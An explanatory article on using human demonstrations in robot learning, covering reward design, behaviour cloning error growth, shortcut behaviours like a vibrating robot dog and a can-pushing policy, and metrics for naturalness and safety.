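# Using human demonstrations to keep learned robot behaviour natural and safe

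## Robot policies, rewards and demonstrations

In learning from demonstration, people show a robot how to do a task and an algorithm turns the recordings into a controller. Engineers use this method alone or combine it with reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries out movements and an algorithm reinforces the ones that earn a high score. If the score only measures whether the robot reaches a goal, the robot can learn to move in jerky, violent or strange ways. Recordings of people show how they move, and researchers have found several ways to use this information in training. The resulting movement may still be unsafe for people nearby.

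One task will serve as the example: a robot arm has to place a cup on a table where someone is sitting.

### Policies, rewards and trial and error

The arm's policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network in current systems, that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Many times a second, the policy takes in the state and outputs an action, such as a new target angle for each joint. The state is the set of facts about the arm and its surroundings that bear on the next move, including the joint angles, the position of the cup and, ideally, the position of the person. In practice, the robot can only estimate the state from sensor readings, so the policy cannot react to the person's forearm if no sensor detects it.

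The task reward is the score for how well the goal is being met. For the cup it could be 1 at the moment the cup stands upright on the table and 0 at every other step. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, describe a bare signal of completion like this as the ideal case, and add that designers may have to shape the reward in practice, for instance with points for partial progress. The algorithm then maximises a sum over the whole attempt, the discounted return, which *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, gives in this form:

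J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, typically a little below 1. E is an average over many attempts, because each is partly random. With γ = 0.99, a cup placed after 50 steps contributes 0.61 and one placed after 100 steps contributes 0.37, so the sum is larger for the faster placement. The sum has no term for the arm's path or its speed near the person unless the designer adds one to r.

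Reinforcement learning raises this sum by trial and error. An untrained policy makes more or less random movements. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm changes the network so that actions that led to a higher return become more likely. Early attempts mostly fail and would be unsafe beside a seated person, so training commonly takes place in a physics simulator. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) adds that a simulator supplies enough learning cycles, and that feedback from real hardware may be late or incomplete. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) distinguishes projects that train wholly in simulation and transfer the policy unchanged, those that add some practice on the hardware, and those that use no simulator. *LeRobot* cites a system that combines learned rewards with human interventions and reaches near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks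 in only one to two hours of real-world training.

Learned policies succeed less often on real robots than in simulation. *ExoStart* (Si, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot hand to insert and turn a key in a lock. The policy succeeded in 99% of attempts in simulation, while a camera-based copy of it succeeded in 56% of 50 attempts on the real robot. Part of that drop may come from the change of input, because the original policy was given information about the scene that the copy had to work out from images.

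### What a demonstration records

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task or movement. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, orders the methods by how far their recordings are from commands a robot could execute, and the table below roughly follows that order.

| Method | What the recording holds | What it commonly lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control of the robot | Camera images, joint positions, commands, the robot's response | Contact force, unless the robot has force sensors; the operator's body pose |
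| VR headset and glove | Finger angles and hand position; with a simulated robot, its states and actions too | Any sense of touch for the demonstrator |
| Exoskeleton built like the robot's hand | Joint angles that map directly onto the robot; positions of hand and object | Motor commands; contact force, unless the device has force sensors |
| Motion capture | Accurate paths of the body and of objects | Robot actions; contact force; scenes outside an equipped laboratory |
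| Video | Appearance, order of steps, visible movement | Robot actions; contact force; directly measured body pose |

Remote control gives the most directly usable data. For the cup task, a person might move a small replica of the arm while the real arm copies it. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes such leader–follower rigs alongside VR controllers, joysticks and kinesthetic teaching, in which the person holds the robot and guides it through the motion. Every interface affects the recordings. VR controllers, for instance, can add delay and reduce precision, and a matched leader arm often suits only one design of robot.

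Force is the most important information missing from demonstration data for robots that work near people. Ye and colleagues list DROID, a collection of about 76,000 recordings, as containing images, joint readings, actions and language but no force measurements. In such data, a light brush against someone's hand and a hard knock may look much the same. Adding a force sensor solves only part of the problem. *Physical AI* points out that a wrist sensor measures the net force, not its distribution over the fingertips, and that reducing a fast force signal to the frame rate of video can hide the peak force of a collision.

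Gloves and VR headsets let people demonstrate with their own fingers. Rajeswaran and colleagues used them to collect 25 successful demonstrations per task on a simulated five-fingered hand. Turning a pen within the hand was hard to demonstrate because the VR system gave no sense of touch, so the team instead used recordings from a policy it had trained by reinforcement learning. *WHED* (2026), a paper on a wearable hand exoskeleton, notes that gloves also let the wearer's hand move beyond the robot's range of motion, so the robot often cannot perform the recorded movement.

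An exoskeleton with the same joints and limits as the robot removes that mismatch. In *ExoStart*, the wearer handled real objects and felt them through soft pads, while sensors logged the finger joints 200 times a second. The recordings contained no motor commands, so Si and colleagues searched in simulation for control inputs that would reproduce the recorded motion. This turned 13 demonstrations of the key task into 68 usable trajectories.

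Motion capture and video record human movement without a robot-shaped device, but they require an extra step, called retargeting, to convert the movement for the robot's different body. *Ego2Real* (2026) adds that recordings from vision alone do not directly capture physical contact, so its method pairs first-person images with touch measurements. *Physical AI* treats poses reconstructed from video as action proxies of varying reliability and advises against labelling them as true robot actions.

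The simplest demonstrations record nothing about the demonstrator. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation for a Soft Robotic Hand from Human Demonstrations*, Gupta, Eppner and colleagues (2016) tracked only the objects that people moved, such as a valve and the beads of an abacus. They then used reinforcement learning to train an air-filled robot hand to produce the same motion. In the cup example, a recording like this would include the cup's path over the table but nothing about the arm that moved it.

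### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

The most direct use of demonstrations is behaviour cloning, the supervised training of a policy to output the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The recordings become a long list of pairs, each consisting of a state s and the action a that the person took there. Training then adjusts the policy to minimise

Σ ℓ( π(s), a )

where ℓ measures the mismatch, for instance the squared difference between two sets of joint angles. The method needs no reward and involves little risky exploration. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe cloning and related imitation methods as the main basis of modern large-scale robot control.

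Its classic weakness arises because a robot's actions shape what it senses next, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) stress in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Ordinary supervised learning, however, assumes that new cases resemble the training cases. Suppose the cloned policy drifts a few centimetres to the left while carrying the cup. If no demonstrator was ever there, the recordings contain no correction, so the next action is a guess that may carry the arm further off. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets is called distribution shift.

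Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad the damage can get. Let the task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator's choice in the situations the demonstrator visits. The total cost C then satisfies

C(policy) ≤ C(demonstrator) + T²ε

Over T steps, the chance of at least one departure is at most Tε. After the first departure, the policy may be in unfamiliar situations, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the two gives a bound of T²ε on the extra cost, which quadruples when the task is twice as long. At 20 steps a second, a five-second placement of the cup has T = 100, so with ε = 0.001 the bound is 10. It would be 0.1 if each mistake added cost only at the step where it occurred.

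Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learned policy controls the robot, the demonstrator gives the right action for each situation the robot reaches, and those pairs join the training data for the next round. If the demonstrator can recover from a mistake with little further error, the policy's extra error grows in proportion to the task length T instead of T². However, someone has to be available to correct the robot while it makes mistakes.

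Researchers still disagree about how often the squared growth occurs outside the worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid squared growth, even one that can query the demonstrator. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) obtained linear growth from cloning alone, using a suitable measure of mismatch and added assumptions. The main assumptions were that the demonstrator is consistent and that a single policy is reused at every step. On a simulated walking robot, their clone's shortfall did not grow with episode length.

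*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a much more pessimistic result for actions that vary continuously, such as joint angles. The errors of a smooth policy without randomness can grow exponentially with episode length, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. The optimistic guarantees require the policy to match the demonstrator so exactly that it generally can't when actions are continuous. The pessimistic result is more relevant to a robot arm, though it also relies on specially constructed hard cases.

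One way engineers get around the problem is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out before checking its sensors again. Park and Levine tested this on two simulated manipulation tasks, with an unlimited supply of fresh scripted demonstrations. Policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while those that committed to 25 actions did far better. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit to the use of earlier observations, made when the robot had drifted less. But at 50 actions a second, the standard rate of Park and Levine's benchmark, a chunk of 25 lasts half a second, and during that time the policy does not respond if the person at the table reaches for the cup.

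Varied recordings also help. Rajeswaran and colleagues added small random disturbances to the joints, up to 0.1 radians, so that their data would cover more than the ideal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supports both techniques with theory, showing that each can prevent errors from growing exponentially, under different conditions.

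Rajeswaran and colleagues argue that pure imitation cannot exceed the demonstrator's abilities because it does not take task performance into account. A cloned policy might smooth over an occasional fumble, but nothing in its training guides it towards a better grip than the one demonstrated. A reward can provide that guidance, which is a large part of the case for combining rewards with imitation. Si and colleagues began many practice attempts from states along the demonstrated movements and rewarded only success. They report that the resulting policies outperformed the 9 to 15 human demonstrations used for each task.

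### Naturalness and physical safety

Naturalness is how closely movement resembles human movement, or how human-like observers judge it to be. Physical safety means that harm to people, objects or the robot is unlikely and, if it happens, minor. The arm with the cup can easily have only one of these properties.

A robot that carries hot coffee across a table in one quick sweep, just above a seated person's forearm, may look graceful, and people often pass cups to each other this way. The movement is still unsafe, because the person could raise that arm and hit a heavy machine and a scalding drink. If the robot instead bends its elbow to an angle no human joint allows, creeps round the far edge of the table, stops twice for no visible reason and sets the cup down well away from anyone, it looks bizarre but hurts nobody.

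*Physical AI* makes the same point when it warns that natural human movements may violate a robot's safety constraints. The distinction between natural and safe movement also affects how to read experiments. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that policies trained with demonstrations moved more naturally and coped better with changes in the environment. They tested a simulated hand with a ball, a pen, a door and a hammer, with no person in the scene. Coping with such changes is relevant to whether the hand completes its task, but it is not evidence that a bystander would be safe.

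Robot training uses human demonstrations in four main ways. Some methods keep the policy close to the demonstrated actions while reinforcement learning improves it. Others reward the robot for following a recorded movement moment by moment. A looser approach scores how much the robot's movement resembles a collection of human recordings and adds that score to the task reward. A fourth approach infers limits on the robot's behaviour, such as not carrying hot cups over people's arms, from what demonstrators could have done but did not.

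## How a reward for the goal produces awkward or hazardous movement

The reward for the cup task doesn't depend on how the arm moves, so a careful placement, a shove across the table and a placement with the elbow flapping all earn 1 point. Roboticists call such a reward underspecified because it leaves out things the designer cares about. Such gaps rarely matter when people instruct each other, because anyone asked to put down a cup already knows not to hit someone with it. An untrained policy lacks this knowledge, and which of the high-scoring movements it learns depends little on how graceful or safe they are.

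### Why training settles on odd movements

A robot arm with seven joints, a common design, can hold a cup in the same position with its elbow in many different places, and it can reach each of those postures along countless paths. Only a small share of these movements would look natural to a person. If they all earn the same reward, training does not favour the natural ones.

The reward also includes no penalty for effort or impact. People avoid straining and bumping into things because both are unpleasant, but running a simulated motor at full torque for hours doesn't lower the return. A hard knock against the table lowers it only if the cup topples. The algorithm therefore reinforces a violent movement whenever it makes success even slightly more likely.

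Some of the strange movement is left over from exploration. Successful practice attempts usually contain useless random twitches, which the algorithm reinforces along with everything else. Over many attempts, twitches that reduce the return disappear, but those that don't affect it aren't consistently corrected and can become habits. Engineers often switch off the randomness when they deploy a policy, but this doesn't remove habits the network has already learned.

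Simulators make this problem worse, because every physics simulator approximates contact and friction and is therefore wrong in some situations. Movements that work better in the simulator than in reality receive extra return and persist, while those that work worse disappear during training, so the learned behaviour tends to rely on errors that favour the robot.

Finally, the discount factor γ makes a quick success worth more than a slow one, which favours shoving an object over placing it gently. For example, if the arm takes 20 actions a second, the reward arrives after 40 actions for a two-second shove and after 120 for a six-second placement, so the placement's reward is discounted more.

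| | Gentle placement | Shove |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until the cup stands in place | 120 | 40 |
| Return without discounting (γ = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Return with γ = 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Without discounting, the two movements earn the same return. With γ = 0.99, the shove earns more than twice as much as the gentle placement. Even if the placement always works, the shove has the higher average return as long as it succeeds more than 45% of the time (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45).

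A discount factor closer to 1 weakens this preference. At γ = 0.999, the shove would have to succeed 92% of the time to be favoured. But designers often choose γ to make training fast or stable. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reports that 0.97 was helpful for teaching humanoid robots to walk at a commanded speed. In the cup example, that value would favour a shove that worked only 9% of the time.

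### The robot dog that vibrated its feet

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) measured how badly a policy can behave when trained with only a task reward. They trained a four-legged robot, the A1, to move at commanded forward, sideways and turning speeds. The task reward was highest when the robot matched all three exactly.

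The team compared three versions of the reward. One was the task reward alone. Another added 13 hand-written style terms from an earlier walking system, most of them penalties for behaviour that underspecified rewards tend to produce. The last added a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. (A later section explains how a program learns such a reward.)

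To compare the gaits, the team used the cost of transport, a standard measure of how much energy a moving body spends for its weight and speed:

CoT = Σ [τ θ̇]⁺ / (W v)

For each motor, τ is the torque and θ̇ the speed of rotation, so their product is mechanical power. The ⁺ means that power counts only when the motor adds energy. W is the robot's weight and v its speed. The units cancel, so the measure can compare robots of different sizes. A robot with a cost of transport of 1 uses as much energy to travel one metre as would be needed to lift it one metre.

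| | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of transport** | | | | |
| Task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| With 13 hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| With style reward from dog motion | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| **Speed reached (m/s)** | | | | |
| Task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| With 13 hand-written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
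| With style reward from dog motion | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |

The task-only policy did very well on its own reward, staying within 0.02 m/s of every commanded speed and matching all but the slowest more accurately than the other two policies. It did this by vibrating its legs at high speed and with large torques, exploiting inaccuracies in how the simulator handled the feet hitting the ground. At 0.4 m/s, the motors did enough work per metre travelled to lift the robot 14 metres.

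Escontrela and colleagues considered this behaviour "too violent to deploy on a real robot" and studied it only in simulation. They were worried about damage to the robot, so the experiment is evidence about one part of physical safety. The movement was both unnatural and hazardous, which makes it easy to treat the two as one problem. Cost of transport does not directly measure naturalness or safety, and a robot with an efficient, dog-like trot can still collide with a person.

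The 13 hand-written terms removed most of the waste. The dog data then lowered the cost of transport by a further 21% to 32%, depending on the speed. Escontrela and colleagues attribute this to the efficient gaits that dogs have evolved, and to the policy switching gait as the commanded speed rises. The baseline could also explain part of the gap, because penalties chosen specifically to save energy might have done better than borrowed ones.

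### The can that the robot pushed

Starting from demonstrations does not solve the problem if later training rewards only success. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. They first used up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, then reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward of 1 for each successful attempt and 0 for each failed one.

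In one task, the robot had to move a can to a spot beside a pot. Every demonstration consisted of grasping the can, carrying it over and setting it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can into place instead. The same thing happened in tasks where the robot had to put one object to the left or right of another. The table gives success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

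| Demonstrations per task | Can beside pot | Object to the left of another | Object to the right of another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 9.4% → 51.6% | 7.8% → 25.0% | 7.8% → 27.2% |
| 1,000 | 28.1% → 61.2% | 37.5% → 45.3% | 28.7% → 37.5% |

These rates include both pushes and grasps, so they do not measure how much of the gain came from pushing. The demonstrations were still necessary because without any, the policy never succeeded, and training had no successes to reinforce.

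Discounting cannot explain why the policy switched to pushing, since Li and colleagues gave every action in a successful attempt the same credit, however long the attempt took. They point out that pushing and grasping earn equal reward, which made the switch possible but doesn't explain why it happened. One likely reason is that pushing is more reliable, because the robot can't miss a grip or drop the can. The training objective also averages over the actions in each attempt, so each action in a short success gets more weight than one in a long success.

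Li and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's choice of actions departs from that of a reference policy, here the one trained on the demonstrations. They left it out to save memory and time, and because it might limit exploration of new behaviour. They also made the policy's choices more random during practice. A mechanism called clipping limited how far each update could move the policy from its own recent version, but many small updates could still add up to a large departure from the demonstrations. All of this probably made the push easier to find. A KL penalty might not have prevented it, though, if the gain in success had outweighed the penalty.

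Li and colleagues present the push as a discovery. They named it "pushcut", for a push-driven shortcut, and likened it to the "aha moment" reported for the language model DeepSeek-R1, which also learned new behaviour from rewards for correct outcomes. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) kept the finding in the abstract when the work appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The finding deserves the attention because it shows that reinforcement learning can go beyond its training examples. Pushing may be the better method for a closed can on a clear table, because the can never leaves the surface and cannot fall far.

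The same shortcut becomes hazardous when it can harm something the success test ignores. Pushing an open cup of coffee can spill it over the person at the table. If that person's hand lies between the cup and its destination, a push drives the cup into the hand, whereas a grasp-and-carry movement might pass over it. Glassware or the edge of the table along the way would cause similar problems. In each case the cup may still arrive upright, and the attempt would then count as a success and the algorithm would reinforce it.

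Adding a few terms to the reward does not necessarily remove such shortcuts. Nurtdinov, Kornaev and Maloletov (2026), in *RL-Only Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Cable-Driven Robot Embodiment*, briefly report similar behaviour in a simulated robot that moves its gripper with cables. Their reward gave points for getting closer to the target, added a bonus for success and deducted points for commands near the maximum, but it had no term for how the robot touched things. They call the shortcut scientifically useful, as a sign that the policy was really adapting to the reward, and also a reason to improve the reward near the goal.

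### Penalties written by hand

The main alternative to demonstrations is to write the missing preferences into the reward. *T-GMP* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, uses three common penalties. Subtracted from the task reward, they give

r = r_task − w₁‖τ‖² − w₂‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² − w₃‖(aₜ − aₜ₋₁) − (aₜ₋₁ − aₜ₋₂)‖²

The first penalty grows with the motor torques τ. The second grows with the change from one action a to the next. The third grows with the change in that change, so it is zero when a joint target moves steadily in one direction and large when the target shakes back and forth. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each penalty counts.

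Designers can also penalise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this penalty to humanoid robots' feet to stop them from stomping. A separate term can penalise impact. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) penalises landings with a foot force above 1,100 newtons, as well as feet that move vertically faster than 1.5 m/s within 10 cm of the ground. Limits like these may suit a walking robot, but they would not protect a bystander's foot, since a landing at 1,000 newtons incurs no force penalty.

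The weights are hard to choose. In the cup example, suppose the designer subtracts a penalty c when the arm shoves the cup. The shove's return falls to 0.67 × (1 − c), so c has to exceed 0.55 before the gentle placement, at 0.30, scores higher. But if c exceeds 1, a shove scores worse than doing nothing. Early in training, the policy may not have found any other way to move the cup, so it may learn to keep still. Seo and colleagues avoid this by starting with small penalties and raising them as the robot learns to stay upright for longer.

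A real reward contains many such weights, and they interact. Escontrela and colleagues used 13 terms whose weights range from 10 to 0.00000025, partly because the penalised quantities have different units. Seo and colleagues note that rewards for humanoids often have more than 20 terms, which makes the rewards hard to tune and the training brittle. *OmniRetarget* (2025), a paper on converting human movement for humanoids, calls tuning such terms "tedious and fragile".

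A new movement can require different penalty weights in the reward. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a torque penalty weight of 0.02 for walking, 0.03 for goose-stepping and 0.05 for running. Its penalty on action changes is a tenth as strong for goose-stepping as for the other two gaits.

Penalties can also produce odd movement. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) penalised the energy that motors add and tilted gravity early in training to help the simulated robot move forward. Without an extra reward for moving at a reasonable speed, some policies moved on one leg and followed the command poorly, while others walked but used much more energy. When the robot had to walk backwards slowly, it hopped with both feet off the ground, so the team added another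 penalty.

Even so, hand-written terms need no recordings and no conversion from a human body to a robot's, and an engineer can read each term and see which behaviour it discourages. Designers can also address a hazard directly, for example by adding a term for contact force, which demonstrations often lack. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) added a term for softer impacts to a hand-written reward, and the cost of transport fell by 3% to 20% in all six comparisons.

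A short list of reward terms can also be enough. Seo and colleagues trained walking policies for two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, with fewer than ten terms. These covered speed, foot height, posture, foot placement, staying upright and smooth commands. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the policies worked on the real robots. The team describes the resulting behaviour as natural, although it was aiming for robust walking rather than a particular style.

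### Recent comparisons on humanoids

Well-tuned penalties have largely eliminated the violent behaviour seen in the 2022 robot dog, so newer studies compare human motion data with a much stronger baseline. Zhang and colleagues, from the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics, trained one policy with hand-written reward terms alone and another with about three hours of human motion capture. They tested both in simulation on two Atlas humanoids and the smaller G1. The policies followed speed commands about equally well and withstood similar pushes. The policy trained with motion capture usually took longer to reach high speeds, accelerating more gradually, as the people in the recordings had.

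The clearest difference was in appearance. On a real Atlas, the policy trained on human data swung its arms in time with its legs, straightened its knees and rolled each foot from heel to toe. The hand-written policy coordinated its upper and lower body less well and stepped more loudly. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison by eye. They still penalised torque, abrupt actions, sliding feet and jerk when training the policy on human data.

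Choi and colleagues measured energy use on a real G1. They trained one policy with a hand-written reward and another with the same reward plus a style reward learned from 127 clips of human walking. The second policy stood more upright and swung its arms more naturally, and its cost of transport when walking forward was 0.521 instead of 0.581. That 10% saving rests on one trained policy of each kind and a handful of walks. (Choi and colleagues also count the energy that motors absorb, so these values are not comparable with those for the robot dog.)

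In simulation, the saving came with a rise in the average speed error on forward commands, from 0.11 to 0.26 m/s. The robot also failed to make progress in about 16% of attempts, compared with almost none before. The failure rate varied widely between training runs. Choi and colleagues link both problems to slower acceleration.

In *Predictive Style Matching*, Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) measured each policy's movement style and tested how well it recovered its balance. Their hand-written reward for the G1 included penalties for foot slip, abrupt actions and impacts. A second policy was also rewarded for matching arm, torso and gait targets, which a separate network trained on human walking predicted from the robot's current leg movement. In simulation, the error in upper-body joint angles relative to a human recording, after correcting for differences in timing, was 2.41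 with the hand-written reward and 0.31 with the predicted targets.

When the team pushed the simulated robots, these two policies fell about equally often. A third policy, which tracked a recorded human movement moment by moment, had the lowest style error but failed to recover about five times as often. Nedelchev and colleagues explain that the recorded pose can differ from the one the robot needs to regain its balance. A G1 weighs about 33 kg and can hurt someone if it falls on them, so the recovery rate matters more than the style score to anyone standing nearby.

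## How naturalness and safety are measured

Nedelchev and colleagues' results show that a good style score does not guarantee that a robot stays upright, so naturalness and safety need separate measures. Researchers can measure naturalness from the robot's movement alone, either by comparing it with human recordings or by showing it to raters. Danger to people also depends on factors such as where a person is sitting, how heavy the robot's arm is and what it is carrying.

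### Error against a reference movement

The simplest measure of naturalness compares the robot with one recorded movement, moment by moment:

E = (1/TK) Σₜ Σₖ ‖ pₜₖ − p̂ₜₖ ‖

Here pₜₖ is the position of body point k at time t, p̂ₜₖ is the position of the same point in the recording, and E is the average distance between them over T moments and K points. *HuBE* (2025), a paper on transferring human behaviour to humanoid robots, calculates this error for positions and a similar one for orientations. It calculates each error once for the hands and head and once for all the chosen body points. The difference matters for the cup task because an arm can hold the cup in exactly the right place with its elbow sticking out.

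Position error is measured in centimetres, so it is easy to interpret, but bad timing increases it greatly. If a robot copies a human reach perfectly but starts half a second late, a hand moving at 0.6 m/s is 30 cm from the reference for most of the reach. An arm that keeps exact time but trembles 1 cm to either side of the recorded path has an error of about 1 cm, even though it looks much worse. This is why Nedelchev and colleagues corrected for timing before they compared joint angles.

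A low error is also weak evidence of natural movement if the reference is poor. *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the gap between the simulated robot's pose and the converted human movement to check whether the robot can perform the movement. A robot that closely followed an unnatural conversion would do well on that test.

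### Smoothness

Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, can be measured without comparing the robot's movement to a reference. *DreamControl* (2025), a method that trains humanoids to follow computer-generated human movements while completing a task, averages the size of the jerk over 1,000 attempts, 500 time steps and 41 points on the body. For picking up an object, DreamControl's average was 148 m/s³, compared with 211 m/s³ for a policy trained on hand-written task rewards.

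Jerk values are hard to compare between studies. Programs usually have to estimate jerk by taking differences between the positions in four neighbouring frames and multiplying by the cube of the frame rate. An error of 1 mm in a single frame can therefore add 3 × 0.001 × 30³ = 81 m/s³ at 30 frames a second, and 648 m/s³ at 60. Some studies also measure jerk at the joints, in rad/s³ rather than m/s³.

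Average jerk can hide a single violent jolt in an otherwise calm movement. *Motion Generation* (2025), a survey of methods and benchmarks, therefore lists other measures, including peak jerk and the percentage of frames with high jerk.

The larger problem is that a movement can have minimal jerk without being humanlike. A robot that stands still has zero jerk, and so does an arm that sweeps across the table at a steady 3 m/s, even if it is about to hit something. *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026) reports average jerk but warns that smoothness alone does not imply naturalness. *ECHO-G* (2026), a system that generates humanoid gestures to accompany speech, instead reports the gap between the robot's average jerk and that of the recorded movements, so a robot can score worse for moving more smoothly than the recordings.

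In *Assessment of human-likeness and naturalness of interceptive arm reaching movement*, Chiovetto, Mukovskiy and colleagues showed people an animated humanoid making reaching movements. Some movements were generated by three control algorithms, and others were recorded from humans with motion capture and converted to the same body. Participants rated the smoothest movements as the most natural and human-like, ahead of the real human ones. The conversion may have introduced flaws into the human movements, but the result still suggests that how closely a movement resembles recorded people can differ from how human it looks to observers.

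Walking robots need further checks for faults that jerk does not detect, such as feet that slide when they should be planted. *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer* counts a foot as planted if it is less than 5 cm above the ground and moves less than 2 cm between frames, then adds up its horizontal drift. This measure misses fast slides, because a foot that moves 2 cm or more between frames no longer counts as planted.

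### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance compares two whole sets of movements, so individual robot movements don't need a matching recording. A program cuts both sets into short windows and describes each window with a list of numbers, called features. These can be joint angles and positions, or the output of a neural network trained on movement. The program then calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ of each set. The covariance records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With H for human and R for robot, the squared distance is

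d² = ‖μ_H − μ_R‖² + Tr( Σ_H + Σ_R − 2(Σ_H Σ_R)^½ )

where Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, this reduces to

d² = (μ_H − μ_R)² + (σ_H − σ_R)²

where σ is the standard deviation, or spread. Suppose the feature is wrist speed. People carrying cups have a mean of 0.6 m/s and a spread of 0.2 m/s, while the policy has a mean of 0.9 and a spread of 0.3. Then d² = 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10, and nine tenths of that comes from the policy's higher average speed. Papers commonly report d² itself, under names such as Fréchet inception distance, Fréchet motion distance and Fréchet gesture distance.

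A distance of 0.10 is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the features and their units, and even two sets of recordings of the same people differ a little by chance. *FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026), a study of humanoids trained with human motion data, therefore divides the distance by the distance between two non-overlapping sets of the human data. A result of 1 means that the robot differs from the recordings about as much as they differ from each other. If the two human sets in the wrist example were 0.002 apart, the policy's score would be 50. When the study's robot had to run to a goal, a policy trained on the task reward alone scored 233 and made abrupt stops and turns.

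Dividing by the distance between two sets of recordings makes scores easier to read but doesn't make them comparable between datasets. That distance is larger when the sets are small or very varied, which makes every policy look better.

The formula also uses only means and covariances. If a person moves the cup at 0.4 m/s half of the time and at 0.8 m/s the other half, the mean is 0.6 m/s and the spread is 0.2 m/s. A policy whose speeds form a single bell curve with the same mean and spread has a distance of zero, even though its most common speed, 0.6 m/s, is one that the person never uses.

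The choice of features can also hide differences in movement. For walking and running, Cheng and colleagues describe each pose with 50 numbers taken from a single frame. This distance compares which poses occur but ignores their order, so a robot that went through the same poses backwards would get the same score. For tennis and box carrying, they use ten frames in a row, covering 0.2 seconds, which captures the speed and direction of movement. Even then, the distance doesn't show whether a movement suits the moment. One of their tennis policies hit 3% of the balls but was closer to the human data, on average, than another that hit 81%.

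Finally, the human data have to be a suitable standard. *HuBE* states that its Fréchet measure assumes the demonstrated movement is appropriate. In *DreamControl*, this assumption seems to have failed for one task. People in the recordings usually picked things up at waist height, whereas the shorter robot often had to reach to shoulder height. The policy trained on hand-written rewards had the better Fréchet distance (0.24 against 0.32), but human raters preferred the other policy 85% of the time.

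### Human judgement

Asking people is the most direct way to find out whether movement looks human. In the largest recent rating study, *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 500 five-second clips of people and 500 of humanoid robots, covering 11 robot models and 15 kinds of action. They transferred the movement in every clip to the same plain digital body so that raters couldn't recognise a robot by its metal shell. Thirty people rated all 1,000 clips from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human), and the team dropped five raters for inconsistency.

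| Action | People | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 4.18 | 2.63 |
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 |

The robots came closest to people in dancing and walking and did worst in fast, dynamic actions. Even real people did not score near 5, so a robot's score means little without a human score to compare it with. The conversion to a digital body may also have affected the results, because the software was designed to reconstruct human poses but was also used on robots.

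In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on 3,142 handwritten letters, and 21 participants rated how human its writing looked. The average was 71.5 out of 100, where 50 was neutral, but the participants did not rate real handwriting or a conventionally programmed robot on the same scale for comparison. Individual participants' averages ranged from 50 to 96, so a different group of raters could easily change the overall score. Participants also judged the finished letters together with the movement, so the score does not measure the movement alone.

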